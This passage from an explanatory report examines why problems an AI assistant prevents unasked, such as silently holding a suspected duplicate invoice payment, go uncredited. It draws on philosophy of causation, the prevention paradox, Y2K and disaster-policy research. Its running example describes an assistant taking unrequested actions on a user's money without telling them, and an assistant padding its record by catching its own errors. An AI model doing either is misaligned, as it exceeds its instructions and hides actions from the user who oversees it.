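# Problems an AI assistant prevents unasked, and why users rarely see them

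## What counts as a problem prevented unasked

An AI assistant is a program that carries out tasks, such as drafting messages, moving files and paying bills, for a person who instructs it in ordinary language. The user requests most of what it does, but sometimes the assistant finds something that looks wrong while working and deals with it before anyone mentions it. If that works, the harm never happens, and the user has little evidence that anything was prevented. The benefits of vaccination programmes and flood defences are hard to see for the same reason, and much of the thinking about this problem comes from outside computing, some of it from philosophers who study causation.

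For example, a small business owner tells an assistant to pay a supplier's invoice for £1,200. While preparing the payment, the assistant finds that £1,200 was transferred to the same supplier the week before, apparently for the same invoice. It holds the second payment, so the £1,200 stays in the account. Nobody had told it to look for duplicates or hold payments.

### Acting, warning, offering and checking

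The hold is an *unasked action*, meaning something an assistant does that the user did not request. A warning is different because the assistant only tells the owner that the invoice looks like a duplicate and leaves the decision to them. An offer ("shall I hold this one?") is also different, because nothing happens to the payment until the owner answers. If the owner had said "pay this, but make sure we haven't already", the hold would follow from a requested check, and the owner would be waiting to hear the result.

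The differences matter here because they affect what the user learns. Warnings and offers are addressed to the user, so they can hardly go unseen, but an assistant can complete an unasked action without telling anyone. *Silent prevention* means averting a problem through an unasked action without telling the user.

The line between asked and unasked is not perfectly sharp, but it is more useful to go by the wording of the instruction and any settings the user has chosen than by what the user would have wanted. Someone who tells a bookkeeper to pay an invoice presumably does not want to pay it twice, so one could argue that the instruction already included checking for an earlier payment. But an assistant that makes this check is still guessing what the user wants, so the check counts as unasked even if the guess is right.

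Researchers have built some of these distinctions into working prototypes. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026) describes SpotMe, a browser extension that follows a person's screen, speech and clicks while they explore a public data dashboard. At each point it chooses between Silence, Ask and Assist. Ask offers help, while Assist is often closer to a warning than to an unasked action as meant here. In a study done before the software was built, a hidden researcher acted as the assistant for 14 participants. When one of them misread 35% on a chart as 70%, the researcher sent the right number in a chat message. The participant hadn't asked for the correction, but it was closer to a warning than to an action.

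*ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) goes further. It describes proactive agents as systems that anticipate a user's needs and start helping without an explicit request, and it presents one that runs on smart glasses and a phone. The system decides when to help and can call other software tools to do so. Of the six proactive systems based on language models that the paper compares, only ProAgent and ContextAgent can call tools. Most of the uses it describes still end in information for the wearer, such as the arrival time of the next bus as the user nears the stop, or a dietary reminder in a restaurant. Holding a payment is different because it changes the user's affairs and need not appear on any display. SpotMe and ProAgent are research prototypes, and neither pays invoices. The spam filter is a more familiar example of software that acts each time without a word.

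### The four cases

An assistant that decides when to step in can make two kinds of mistakes. When Yang and colleagues adapted existing models to make that decision, the models often offered unneeded help and also missed moments when help was needed. There are four possible cases, depending on whether the assistant stepped in and what happened next.

| Case | The invoice | What the owner sees |
|---|---|---|
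| Did not act, problem | The duplicate payment goes out | Two matching lines on the bank statement and £1,200 gone |
| Did not act, no problem | The second invoice was genuine and the supplier gets its money | An ordinary payment |
| Acted, problem | The second invoice was genuine and the hold makes the payment late | A complaint from the supplier, which leads to the held payment |
| Acted, no problem | The payment stays on hold and no loss occurs | An ordinary day |

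A loss gives the owner a reason to look for its cause. The two matching lines lead back to a duplicate payment, and the supplier's complaint leads back to the hold. When the assistant did nothing and nothing went wrong, there is no intervention to discover. Only in the case "acted, no problem" does an intervention go unnoticed because it prevented the loss that would have made someone ask what happened.

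The assistant is slightly worse off if the owner does check the statement. The owner asked for a second payment and the statement shows none, so without an explanation, the assistant appears to have left the task undone.

The same row of the table also covers cases that differ in what the hold achieved, though the owner's day is the same in each. The invoice may have been a duplicate, and the hold kept £1,200 in the account. Or it may have been genuine, from a supplier who is relaxed about dates, so the hold only delayed a payment that nobody was chasing.

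Part of the trouble is that the effect of a prevention is an absence. In *Causation as Influence* (2004), the philosopher David Lewis accepts that absences can be effects, as when a vaccination prevents someone from catching a disease. But he insists that an absence is not a thing of any kind, because where there is an absence, nothing relevant is there. There are also far too many absences. Lewis points out that an absence of nerve gas in the air is keeping us alive right now, and we would not normally want to mention it. The second debit that never reached the owner's account is likewise one of an enormous number of bad things that did not happen on Tuesday.

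An assistant's inactivity is also hard to interpret. Khan and colleagues observe that a system that stays quiet on purpose can look like one that has stopped following. They gave 16 participants an audit view that listed SpotMe's interventions and some of the moments when it had withheld one. Participants could then interpret the silence as a choice and disagree with it. Without a record like this, a user cannot tell whether an assistant checked and chose not to act or was not checking at all.

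### A definition, and some cases that strain it

A *prevented problem* is a harm that would have occurred without the assistant's action and did not occur because of it. Write *A* for the statement that the assistant acted and *H* for the statement that the harm occurred. Then the assistant prevented the harm when three things hold:

$$A, \qquad \neg H, \qquad \neg A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} H$$

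The last line, that the harm would have occurred if the assistant had not acted, is a *counterfactual* conditional. Collins's *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption* describes the usual way of reading such statements, developed by Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. "If *P* were true, *Q* would be true" holds when, among the possible worlds where *P* is true, *Q* is true in the one most like the actual world. For the invoice, we keep the owner's week exactly as it was up to the hold, remove the hold, let events run on, and check whether the £1,200 leaves the account for nothing.

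To judge whether holding a payment prevented a loss, we imagine the same situation with only the hold removed, so the duplicate is still there. A user might instead reason that this assistant holds payments only when it finds a duplicate, so if it had not held this one, there would have been no duplicate and no loss. Philosophers call this *backtracking*, and a user who does it will conclude that a careful assistant never prevents anything. Collins gives the example of a speaker who reasons that if he had just jumped out of the window, there would have to have been a safety net below, since he is not crazy. People do talk like that, but the standard reading excludes it because it changes the past to fit the supposition.

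The comparison also needs a fixed definition of "not acting", which here means carrying out the instruction as given, so that the payment goes out. Compared with an assistant that stopped to ask, the hold might have made no difference, since the owner would probably have answered "don't pay it". That is a fair way to compare two designs of assistant, but a poor way to decide whether a loss was averted.

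The definition covers only actions. The assistant also spared the owner serious harm by not emptying the account on Tuesday, but this omission doesn't count. If it did, the list of prevented problems would have to include every harm, such as harm from nerve gas, that the assistant could have caused but didn't.

Now suppose that the owner placed two real orders, each for £1,200, and the supplier billed both. The second payment would have done no harm, so the hold prevented nothing, however sensible it looked on the evidence the assistant had. If the supplier charges interest on late payments, the hold caused a problem. The owner might still reasonably be glad that the assistant is careful with money in general, even though this hold was not a success.

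Or suppose the hold lapses on Friday and the duplicate goes out then. Collins reports Lewis's remark that we are usually willing to treat a delayed event as the same event, as when somebody postpones a seminar talk instead of cancelling it. By that standard, the hold only delayed the owner's loss from Tuesday to Friday. So a claim of prevention needs a date, at least implicitly. But if a debit on Tuesday would have overdrawn the account and triggered a fee, the hold did prevent the fee, which is a separate harm.

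The harm can also move to somebody else. Imagine that last week's transfer went to a mistyped account number and the supplier never received it. The hold spares the owner a second outlay of £1,200 and leaves the supplier £1,200 short. A tally of the owner's bank balance would record a success. It seems better to say that the hold shifted the harm, and to keep the word "prevented" for harm that nobody ends up bearing. (The owner still owes the money, so the harm may well come back.)

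A harder case arises when the assistant created the danger itself. Collins discusses an example, due to Hartry Field, in which Billy plants a bomb under Suzy's desk, Suzy notices it and takes cover, and she survives unhurt. Some theories of causation cannot easily avoid the result that planting the bomb caused her survival. Collins calls Billy's act a *self-countering threat* because it both endangers Suzy and sets off the response that saves her. Suppose an assistant mistakenly enters an invoice in the payment queue twice, then holds the second copy. Without the hold, the loss would have followed, so the definition as it stands counts the hold as preventing a problem. The right comparison here is instead with a case where the assistant did nothing in the matter at all, and there was never any danger, because otherwise an assistant could build up an impressive record by making mistakes and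 catching them.

The amount at stake is still unclear because suppliers often refund duplicate payments. An assistant that prevents one may save much less than £1,200.

### When something else would have stopped it

The hardest case to classify is a common one, in which another safeguard would have caught the problem anyway. For example, if the owner's bank checks for duplicates itself and would have blocked the second payment an hour later, it is unclear whether the assistant prevented the loss.

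Philosophers argue over an example with the same structure, which Lewis takes from Michael McDermott. A fielder catches a ball. Just further along the ball's path is a high, thick, sturdy wall, with a window behind it. Did the catch keep the window from breaking?

One can argue that the catch protected the window. Between them, the fielder and the wall kept it safe, and since the ball never reached the wall, the protection must have come from the fielder. Ordinary cases of causation seem to support this. In one of Collins's examples, Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle while Billy stands by, ready to throw a second rock if she doesn't. The bottle would have broken without her, but her throw still plainly broke it. If Billy's presence doesn't stop Suzy's throw from being the cause, it is not obvious why the wall should stop the catch from being what protected the window.

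One can also argue that the catch did not save the window. The wall kept the window safe whatever the fielder did, so it was never in danger. On this view, the window differs from the bottle in an important way. We can follow Suzy's rock all the way to the bottle it shattered, but nothing happened to the window, and no process connects the catch to the window.

Lewis thinks we are entitled to either answer, and he explains why we waver. On his account, one event causes another when a chain of influence connects them. Roughly, an earlier event influences a later one if changing whether, when or how the earlier one happens would change the later one. The catch clearly influences whether there is a ball just beyond the fielder's hand. Whether it makes any difference to the window depends on which possibilities we are willing to consider. The ball might have gone over the wall, or had enough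 energy to go through it. The catch prevented the breakage if we take such possibilities seriously, but not if we dismiss them as too far-fetched. Lewis credits John Collins with suggesting that our intuitions depend on how far-fetched we find the idea of the ball getting past the wall.

That suggestion also applies to the bank, and it makes the case less puzzling. Unlike a ball going through a sturdy wall, a payment getting past a duplicate check is realistic, because the check might compare only payments made on the same day, or miss an invoice whose amount differs by a few pence. The weaker the backup, the more natural it is to say that the hold prevented the loss. The *probability of prevention* is the probability that the loss would have happened without the hold, given that nothing went wrong, and it can lie anywhere between a clear no and a clear yes.

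For a single past event, the definition above gives the stricter answer. If the bank would have blocked the payment anyway, the hold stopped the payment but did not prevent the loss. This is *preempted prevention*, in which an action stops a harm that something else would have stopped. The stricter answer has the advantage of keeping assistants from claiming credit for preventing losses the user would never have suffered.

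It also has a drawback, which appears when the owner applies it to each safeguard in turn. Neither the assistant's hold nor the bank's check made a difference while the other was in place, but together they prevented the loss. An owner who concludes that both are useless and switches both off will pay the invoice twice. "The hold prevented nothing" describes only one payment with the bank's check in place, so it is a bad reason to remove the hold unless somebody has made sure that the check will stay.

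Praise may follow different rules again. Talbert (2012), in *Praise and Prevention*, argues that a person can prevent an unwelcome outcome, and deserve praise for it, even if the outcome had no chance of occurring. In his examples, someone blocks a basketball shot that could not have gone in anyway. If a force field would have sprung up to stop the ball, the blocker still prevents the basket, because the field had not yet done anything and the block explains why the ball stayed out. If the field was there permanently, the blocker only keeps the ball from hitting the field. On Talbert's view, a check that the bank runs when a payment arrives would be like the field that springs up, and the hold would get credit. If the owner had closed the account the day before, so that no payment could leave it, the hold would get none. The strict definition treats both situations alike. Talbert's distinction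 is probably closer to how people thank others, but "credit" can mean other things besides thanks.

### Three things people call credit

In the broad sense, a user gives an assistant *credit* by judging that a good outcome was due to it, and shows this through ratings, trust or keeping a feature switched on. This sense combines three things that can occur separately.

Suppose the owner finds the held payment on Thursday and works out what happened. The thought "without that hold I would have paid twice" is a *causal judgement*, and each of the hard cases above is a way for it to be false. Thinking better of the assistant is *esteem*. Esteem can depend on how careful the assistant was as well as on how things turned out, so the owner may still think better of the assistant after learning that the bank would have caught the payment, or even that there were two orders. Leaving automatic holds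 on or turning them off is *behaviour*.

Prototype studies give some reason to keep these apart. In the SpotMe study, participants could let the system follow their screen, speech and clicks while limiting its initiative to Ask or Silence, so people can evidently want an assistant to keep watching without wanting it to act. In the earlier study with the hidden researcher, participants responded positively to 38 of the 70 interventions they had not requested. Khan and colleagues report that the others often failed because the timing was bad, the help was unwelcome, or the researcher should have asked first or held back, even when participants accepted the same kind of help elsewhere. Both studies were small and used staged sessions, so they show that the three can separate but give little evidence of how often they do.

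Questionnaires have a related weakness. Yang and colleagues report that 85% of the 20 people in their user study were satisfied with ProAgent and willing to use it in daily life. These answers show participants' opinions of the system and their stated intentions. They don't show whether participants thought any particular piece of help had prevented a problem, or whether they would still wear the glasses after a few months of routine help such as bus times.

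Behaviour can mislead in the other direction. An owner who never opens the settings page may leave automatic holds on for years without having any opinion about whether they have saved money.

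## The prevention paradox and the preparedness paradox

In common speech, "the prevention paradox" refers to two ideas. The first, from epidemiology, is that a preventive measure that greatly benefits a population may do very little for each person in it. The second is that people see little harm after a successful preparation and wrongly conclude that there was little danger to begin with. This mistake is better called the *preparedness paradox*, but people often called it the prevention paradox during the COVID-19 pandemic. An assistant that holds duplicate payments can run into both.

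### Large benefits in small shares

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose first described the prevention paradox in *Strategy of prevention* (1981), drawing on work on heart disease. He returned to it in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations*, which was based on a 1984 lecture. He observed that doctors naturally try to find and protect the people at highest risk, and he showed the limits of that approach with figures on Down's syndrome births by the mother's age. Mothers under 30 had minimal individual risk but were so numerous that they accounted for half the cases, while mothers aged 40 and over had a high individual risk but accounted for only 13%. Rose thought it was common for a large number of people at small risk to produce more cases than a small number at high risk.

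A measure meant to prevent most cases therefore usually has to reach the low-risk majority, nearly all of whom would have been fine without it. Such a measure "offers little to each participating individual", a phrase Christopher Thompson uses in discussing the ethics of the paradox.

The same arithmetic applies to software. Suppose 100,000 people use an assistant that checks for duplicate payments, and the check averts a loss for 1 user in 500 each year. It saves 200 users and gives the other 99,800 nothing to notice. If each loss would have been £1,200, the check saves £240,000 a year, or £2.40 per user. Someone who keeps the assistant for ten years has about a 2% chance of ever being one of the people it saves. (The 200 don't notice anything either, unless somebody tells them.)

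Suppose that 1,000 of the users keep chaotic accounts and each have a 1 in 20 chance of a duplicate payment. They account for 50 of the 200 averted losses. The other 150 are spread among 99,000 tidy users, who each have a 1 in 660 chance. A developer who offered the check only to the chaotic users would fail to prevent three quarters of the losses, even though nearly every tidy user could truthfully say they had never needed the check.

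None of this depends on anyone being wrong. Even if the developer published all the figures, the check would be worth £2.40 a year to the average user, and a user who found it more annoying than that could reasonably switch it off. Thompson points out that the prevention paradox is not obviously a paradox in the philosophers' sense. It raises the question of whether to adopt preventive measures from which the typical person can't expect to gain. He considers it important that the burdens and benefits of the choice fall on the same people. That seems right for the invoice check too, which resembles insurance because each user puts up with a small nuisance in exchange for a small chance of avoiding a large loss.

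The prevention paradox is hard to keep in mind, even for people who know it well. In *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, Stephen John recalls an epidemiologist who gave a talk on Rose's work and then complained that a friend had been fined for driving "just over 80" on the motorway. The epidemiologist asked why anyone should bother with people like his friend when there were boy racers about. John allows that people may be bad at this kind of reasoning, but he prefers the explanation that we have good ethical reasons both to help those in the greatest danger and to improve outcomes across the whole population, and sometimes can't do both.

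Rose also saw an advantage in concentrating on high-risk people. Doctors, he wrote, are rightly uncomfortable about intervening where nobody asked for their help, and a worrying test result gives both them and the patient a reason to act. He and his colleagues screened about 20,000 London civil servants, picked out about 1,500 smokers with other signs of high risk, and gave a random half of them advice on stopping. Rose called the results excellent and thought this was because the men knew they had a special reason to stop. He suspected that the mystique of the instruments helped, too. An organized user whose assistant silently checks every payment has had no such test result, and so has no particular reason to think the check is for them.

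### Mistaking a successful defence for a small danger

In the preparedness paradox, people can see how much harm occurred with the preparation in place, but not how much would have occurred without it. If little harm occurred, the preparation may have prevented a lot of harm, or there may never have been much to prevent. The mistake is to conclude from the low harm alone that little would have occurred without the preparation.

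If everyone knew the true facts, Rose's paradox would remain because the benefit to each person would still be small, but the preparedness paradox would disappear because it consists of a false belief about $H_0$. The preparedness paradox also doesn't need a large population. The business owner who sees one uneventful month and decides that the supplier never bills twice may be making the mistake alone, about a single held invoice. The two paradoxes can reinforce each other. Because the benefit to each person is small, most users will go years without needing the check, which can lead them to conclude that nobody needs it.

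The mistake matters because people act on it. Families may skip a vaccine because the disease has become rare, and people build houses behind a levee because the land no longer floods.

Accusing someone of the preparedness paradox, however, assumes that the danger was large. If it was small, a person who dismisses the danger after a quiet outcome is right. The accusation therefore needs evidence about $H_0$ that doesn't come from the quiet outcome, and such evidence is often hard to get, as the argument over the Year 2000 computer bug shows.

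### The Year 2000 bug

Many older programs stored the year as two digits to save memory, so a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900. By the late 1990s, people feared that this would disrupt banks, power grids and hospitals as soon as the date changed. Governments and companies worked to find and repair the fault, at a worldwide cost of about US$300 billion according to an article in The Conversation, and as much as US$500 billion according to *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005). In the first hour of 2000, the worst failure reported in Australia or New Zealand was a bus ticket machine that stamped the wrong date.

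John Koskinen, who coordinated the US government's work on the Y2K bug, said the world as we knew it would have ended if everybody had stopped working on it two years earlier. Quiggin thinks most of the money was wasted. He concedes that the repairs prevented some fairly minor problems and brought some side benefits, but argues that for most systems it would have been enough to wait and repair whatever broke, a policy known as "fix on failure". He would have kept a vigorous repair effort only for the few systems that could not be allowed to stop. Quiggin had published sceptical articles in 1999, so he had a position to defend, but he can't have arrived at it by looking at the quiet outcome.

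His main evidence comes from those who prepared little. Italy's official body for the bug first met in February 1999, and its head estimated later that year that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Italy repaired only critical systems, and most advocates of a serious effort considered even those repairs inadequate. Much of Eastern Europe ignored the problem almost entirely. A British taskforce advised travellers to stay away from Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around New Year. Little went wrong in any of them, and small firms and schools that had not prepared reopened in January with few difficulties.

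Quiggin also argues that experience in 1999 already pointed to few failures in 2000. Many organisations had begun their 2000 financial year, so their accounting software already had to handle the new date. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would come during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a failure of a critical system in 1999, Quiggin reckoned that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero. The argument is somewhat weaker for the many organisations that had been repairing their software for years by then, because the repairs could explain their lack of failures in both years. It works better for the poorly prepared organisations that also made the change without trouble.

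The article in The Conversation argues the opposite. It accepts that some countries, such as South Korea and Russia, did little to prepare and avoided serious problems, as did many small businesses. But software companies had sent out repaired versions of their programs worldwide, which also protected people who had done nothing, an effect called a *spillover*.

Spillovers weaken the comparison between prepared and unprepared countries in a specific way. Let $F(a,b)$ be the number of failures in a country, where $a$ is 1 if that country repairs its systems and 0 if it doesn't, and $b$ records in the same way whether the rest of the world does. Comparing Italy with Australia tells us at best about

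$$F(0,1) - F(1,1),$$

which is what a country gains from its own repairs when everyone else is making theirs. Whether the bug was dangerous depends on

$$F(0,0) - F(1,1),$$

which is what everybody's repairs achieved together. If Italian offices were running programs that an American company had already corrected, the difference between the countries could be close to zero while the joint effect was enormous. The fielder and the wall had the same structure in the previous section, and so did the assistant and the bank.

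Quiggin has two replies. If the problem required engineers to check huge numbers of individual devices, according to the official account, then nobody in Italy could have got that work done for free by waiting for other countries. And if waiting did work, Australia should have considered waiting too. The second reply is a good argument about Australia's budget, for which the smaller difference is the relevant one, but it doesn't show that the danger was small, since somebody had to write the corrected software.

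The strength of the spillovers must have depended on the kind of system. A correction to a widely sold accounting package helps everyone who installs it, whereas a program that a bank wrote for itself in the 1970s gains nothing from repairs made abroad. So the best test would be old, custom-written systems in places that repaired very little. Quiggin makes a related argument in reply to officials who suggest that other countries were less exposed because they were less advanced. By the standard account, places with the oldest programs should have suffered most. But Italy did work on its critical systems, so its quiet New Year is weak evidence of what would have happened without that work.

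Better evidence would come from running unrepaired copies of the programs with the clock set forward and recording what broke, how badly, and how long it took to fix. The article in The Conversation refers to "ample evidence" from code reviews and preparedness exercises but gives no count of the failures the repairs prevented. Governments didn't provide one either. Quiggin complains that Australia accounted for a programme costing an estimated A$12 billion with a 17-page report that didn't try to compare costs with benefits.

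The US government's final report mentioned surveys from before the date change in which over 70% of companies said they had already had a Year 2000 glitch, almost none of which the public had heard about. Both sides can cite this, because the fault was evidently real and widespread, but companies had also fixed it after it appeared without inconveniencing anyone. On the evidence the two sides offer, Quiggin seems right about small firms and ordinary office equipment. Neither side offers much evidence about the critical systems of banks and utilities.

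The dispute also shows that a quiet outcome doesn't prove the people who prepared were right. Quiggin thinks this is part of why the spending grew so large. An official who recommended waiting would gain little by being right and would be blamed for any serious failure, perhaps in court. Recommending that everything be repaired carried almost no risk, because a quiet New Year could always be credited to the repairs. The management researchers Nelson Repenning and John Sterman have made the more usual, opposite complaint about companies, that prevention earns no credit. An assistant that holds payments is in a similar position to the cautious official. If a supplier never bills twice, an assistant that needlessly holds one genuine invoice a month will also finish the year with no duplicate payments.

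### Relief, preparedness and votes

The Year 2000 dispute concerns a single event. US disaster policy offers many more, along with a measure of credit that people don't give lightly, their votes. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined election results, federal spending and disaster damage in US counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They counted as relief the money spent after a disaster, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and as preparedness the money spent beforehand, such as flood control. Their model was roughly

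$$V_{ct} = \beta_R \ln(1 + R_{ct}) + \beta_P \ln(1 + P_{ct}) + \text{controls},$$

where $V_{ct}$ is the vote share of the president's party in county $c$ at election $t$, and $R_{ct}$ and $P_{ct}$ are dollars of relief and preparedness per person over the three years before. The controls covered disaster damage, the party's previous share, lasting differences between counties, and anything that affected the whole country in a given year.

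Relief spending won votes. An increase from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party. The estimate for preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it was precise enough for Healy and Malhotra to rule out that voters rewarded both kinds of spending equally.

The preparedness spending that voters ignored was apparently valuable. In a separate analysis, Healy and Malhotra found that 1% more of it over two election cycles was associated with 0.105% less damage in the next. Damage averaged $47.0 billion a cycle, so an extra $6.7 million in spending saved about $49.4 million, or $7.37 per dollar. Including savings in later cycles, with 4% interest and 6% annual wear on whatever the money built, raised the estimate to about $15 per dollar. That figure is an average over past projects,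 and Healy and Malhotra warn that the next project would probably save less. It is also imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly $3 to $27 if their standard error and other assumptions are correct.

Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons why preparedness won no votes. One is the problem at the centre of this report, that citizens cannot observe what the disaster would have done without the preparation. Their data didn't let them test this directly, but they did test some of the others. Voters ignored preparedness projects even when these began and ended within a single presidential term, which counts against the idea that voters were crediting the wrong president. They ignored large projects as well as small ones. Spending in the final year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, so voters weren't simply responding to the most recent spending.

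The explanation that found some support makes the lesson for prevention less clear. Voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals. Relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, won no more votes than preparedness did, although both the damage and the clearing were visible. So part of what looks like indifference to prevention may be indifference to shared benefits of any kind. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward prevention that benefited them personally. When an assistant holds a duplicate payment, the user does benefit personally, so the result should be applied to assistants with caution.

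### What people say they want

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters "seem interested only in the cure". Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) object in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that votes for presidents don't reveal what people think about prevention. They asked people directly, surveying 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023, from panels that were not random samples. They told respondents that prevention is spending before a disaster and relief is spending afterwards, and that more spending might mean higher taxes. When asked which the government should put first, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief.

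People can easily agree that prevention is good, so the survey tested how firm that preference was. Before it mentioned prevention or relief, respondents wrote down whatever came to mind about disaster spending, and 30% brought up prevention, compared with 33% for relief. People who read lists of arguments for both still supported prevention more strongly.

They also asked each respondent to rate hypothetical governors running for re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Raising spending on prevention improved a governor's rating 3.3 times as much as raising spending on relief. *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, a Georgia Tech summary, describes this as Americans voting for candidates who favour prevention, although respondents were rating hypothetical candidates.

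The real votes in the study were on spending measures. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures asked voters at general elections to approve 11 measures devoted to disaster preparedness. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all such referendums over a similar period. With only 11 measures, the difference amounts to less than one referendum. Gilens and colleagues claim only that prevention is about as popular as other things on the ballot. That seems fair, though legislators may hold such votes when a recent disaster has made them easy to win.

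Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, posed the choice differently, asking Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparation and disaster relief. The median respondent gave about 48% to preparation. Bechtel and Mannino emphasise that this is significantly below half. Gilens and colleagues read the same number as strong support because it is far above the share the US government spends on preparation. Both readings are accurate, but the researchers disagree about which benchmark matters.

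In an experiment, Bechtel and Mannino told a random third of their 2,618 respondents that more investment in preparedness could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. That group allocated about $5 million more to preparation than people who weren't given this information, whose average was about $44 million. Personal experience of disasters made no consistent difference, whether measured by respondents' own reports or by county damage records. A plausible explanation is that living through a flood teaches a person what a flood costs, but not how much of the damage a dam would have prevented. The Katrina figures supplied that counterfactual, although the effect was modest and Bechtel and Mannino measured it within the same survey.

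### Wanting prevention and rewarding it afterwards

The surveys and the election results don't have to conflict. Someone can favour prevention in advance and fail to reward it later without changing their values, because the two judgements draw on different information. A survey respondent compares two plans that a researcher has just described, while a voter looking back has to find out that the preparation took place and then work out how much worse things would have been without it.

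The experiment with hypothetical governors removed the first difficulty by telling respondents what each governor had spent. The second didn't arise, because respondents never learned whether a disaster followed. The results therefore measure credit for well-publicised effort. Gilens and colleagues acknowledge this when they suggest that real voters may not hear about preparedness, while relief comes just after an event that gets heavy news coverage.

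A little evidence suggests that publicity helps. In the late 1990s, the US emergency agency FEMA gave 57 communities preparedness grants through Project Impact, a programme that worked closely with local businesses and community leaders. Healy and Malhotra compared the 1996 and 2000 elections and found that the Democrats' share of the vote moved 1.9% more in their favour in the participating counties than elsewhere. They call this result only suggestive because they could not control for other differences between the counties. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. Project Impact was later credited with limiting the damage.

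The preference for prevention may fade when nothing happens. In late 2006, the year after Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there ranked hurricane protection and levees as their top concern. The surveys asked slightly different questions, so the real drop was probably smaller than these figures suggest, but the wording probably doesn't explain all of it.

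Damage makes people think about preparation. Gilens and colleagues cite a survey from a large US city that had flooded badly shortly before a mayoral election. Most respondents had a view on whether government policy had left their neighbourhood better or worse prepared, and those views were linked to opposition to the mayor. Fewer people would presumably have thought about this if the city had not flooded.

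The business owner could go through the same sequence. In January, the owner switches on automatic holds because paying an invoice twice sounds expensive. By December, the owner has seen no duplicates and switches the holds off to avoid occasional delays. The owner still thinks prevention is worthwhile but has lowered their estimate of how often suppliers bill twice. Whether the new estimate is sensible depends on how many duplicates the assistant silently held during the year.

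None of these studies follows people through that sequence. To do so, researchers could ask residents how much they value flood defences, wait for a storm that the defences mostly contain, and then tell a random half what the city had built and how much damage it probably prevented. If only the informed residents gave the mayor much credit, lack of information would largely explain why prevention goes unrewarded. If neither group gave much credit, the stated preference for prevention would look less reliable than the surveys suggest.

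## Credit for prevention in organisations

Voters see little of the disaster preparations they pay for, while managers see their staff every day and can ask what they are working on. Even so, Repenning and Sterman (2001) argue in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* that prevention often earns no more credit at work. They asked why companies so rarely keep up programmes that would improve their work. One of their examples was Total Quality Management, a set of methods for finding and removing the causes of defects. Companies that took it seriously outperformed their competitors, but fewer than 10% of the 1,000 largest US companies had a well-developed programme.

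### The capability trap

The output of any process depends on how long people work and on the *capability* of the process, meaning how much usable output each hour of work yields. Repenning and Sterman treat capability as a *stock*, which is something that fills and drains like water in a tank. Training, maintenance and tracing defects to their causes all add to it after a delay. It also erodes by itself as machines wear out and procedures go out of date. In symbols,

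$$\text{output} = W \times C, \qquad \frac{dC}{dt} = I - E,$$

where $W$ is the time spent working, $C$ is capability, $I$ is the rate at which earlier improvement work adds to capability, and $E$ is the rate of erosion.

A 20% longer working week might raise output by 20%, but only while the overtime continues. An hour spent raising $C$ makes every later hour more productive. This gain takes a few months to appear for something simple, such as a machine in a workshop, and can take several years for product development.

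If output falls below target, managers can ask people to work harder, which raises $W$, or to work smarter, which raises $C$. Either response forms a *balancing loop*, because the shortfall leads to action that reduces it. Working harder is quicker and more certain, so it is the sensible choice in an emergency. For example, when a production line that serves an important customer breaks down, managers have the team repair it rather than take a course on reliability.

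Once people have given up their breaks and evenings, they can only find more working time by cutting maintenance and improvement. Repenning and Sterman call this the *shortcuts* loop. It works well at first, since a machine that misses its scheduled service will usually still run the next day. Later, capability falls, output falls with it, and people respond to the new shortfall by cutting improvement work again.

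That last step is part of the *reinvestment* loop, which reinforces whatever is already happening. In a plant with few breakdowns, mechanics have time to prevent the next ones, so the plant keeps improving. The *capability trap* is the same loop making things worse, as people work harder and harder to keep up with a process that is deteriorating because nobody has time to maintain it. In Repenning and Sterman's simulations, working harder raised output for a while and then left it lower than before, whereas working smarter lowered output at first and then raised it permanently.

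A self-employed person could fall into the trap described so far, because the benefits of shortcuts appear before the problems they cause. The trap doesn't depend on anyone failing to give credit.

People can also cut prevention for a while without seeing any harm. Repenning and Sterman (2002), in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, explain this by separating defects from the underlying problems that produce them, such as a dull cutting tool that spoils part after part. Suppose a factory has 100 such problems, 5 new ones appear each month, and staff fix 15 a month. If managers cut the improvement team so that it fixes only 8, the number of problems still falls by 3 a month. The cut seems safe, so managers cut again, and the team now fixes 4. The number of problems then rises by 1 a month, but by this time the first cut is long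 past and much else has changed at the factory. The preparedness paradox is similar, except that in the factory, conditions really are still improving when managers conclude that they need less prevention.

### Giving the credit to pressure

Managers facing a shortfall also have to decide what caused it. If they think the process is poor, they should improve it, and if they think the staff are lazy, they should push them harder. Repenning and Sterman expect them to blame the staff too often, because a worker is standing next to the defective part, while the real cause may be a change made to a maintenance procedure months ago. Psychologists call this tendency to blame people instead of their circumstances the *fundamental attribution error*.

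Pushing harder then produces misleading evidence. In Repenning and Sterman's example, a team needs six more productive hours per person each week, so its managers apply pressure. People gain two hours by cutting back on breaks and web browsing, and the other four by skipping training, experiments and improvement work. The managers see output rise by six hours' worth but can't see where the hours came from. They conclude that pressure got six hours of extra effort out of a slack workforce, three times the actual two.

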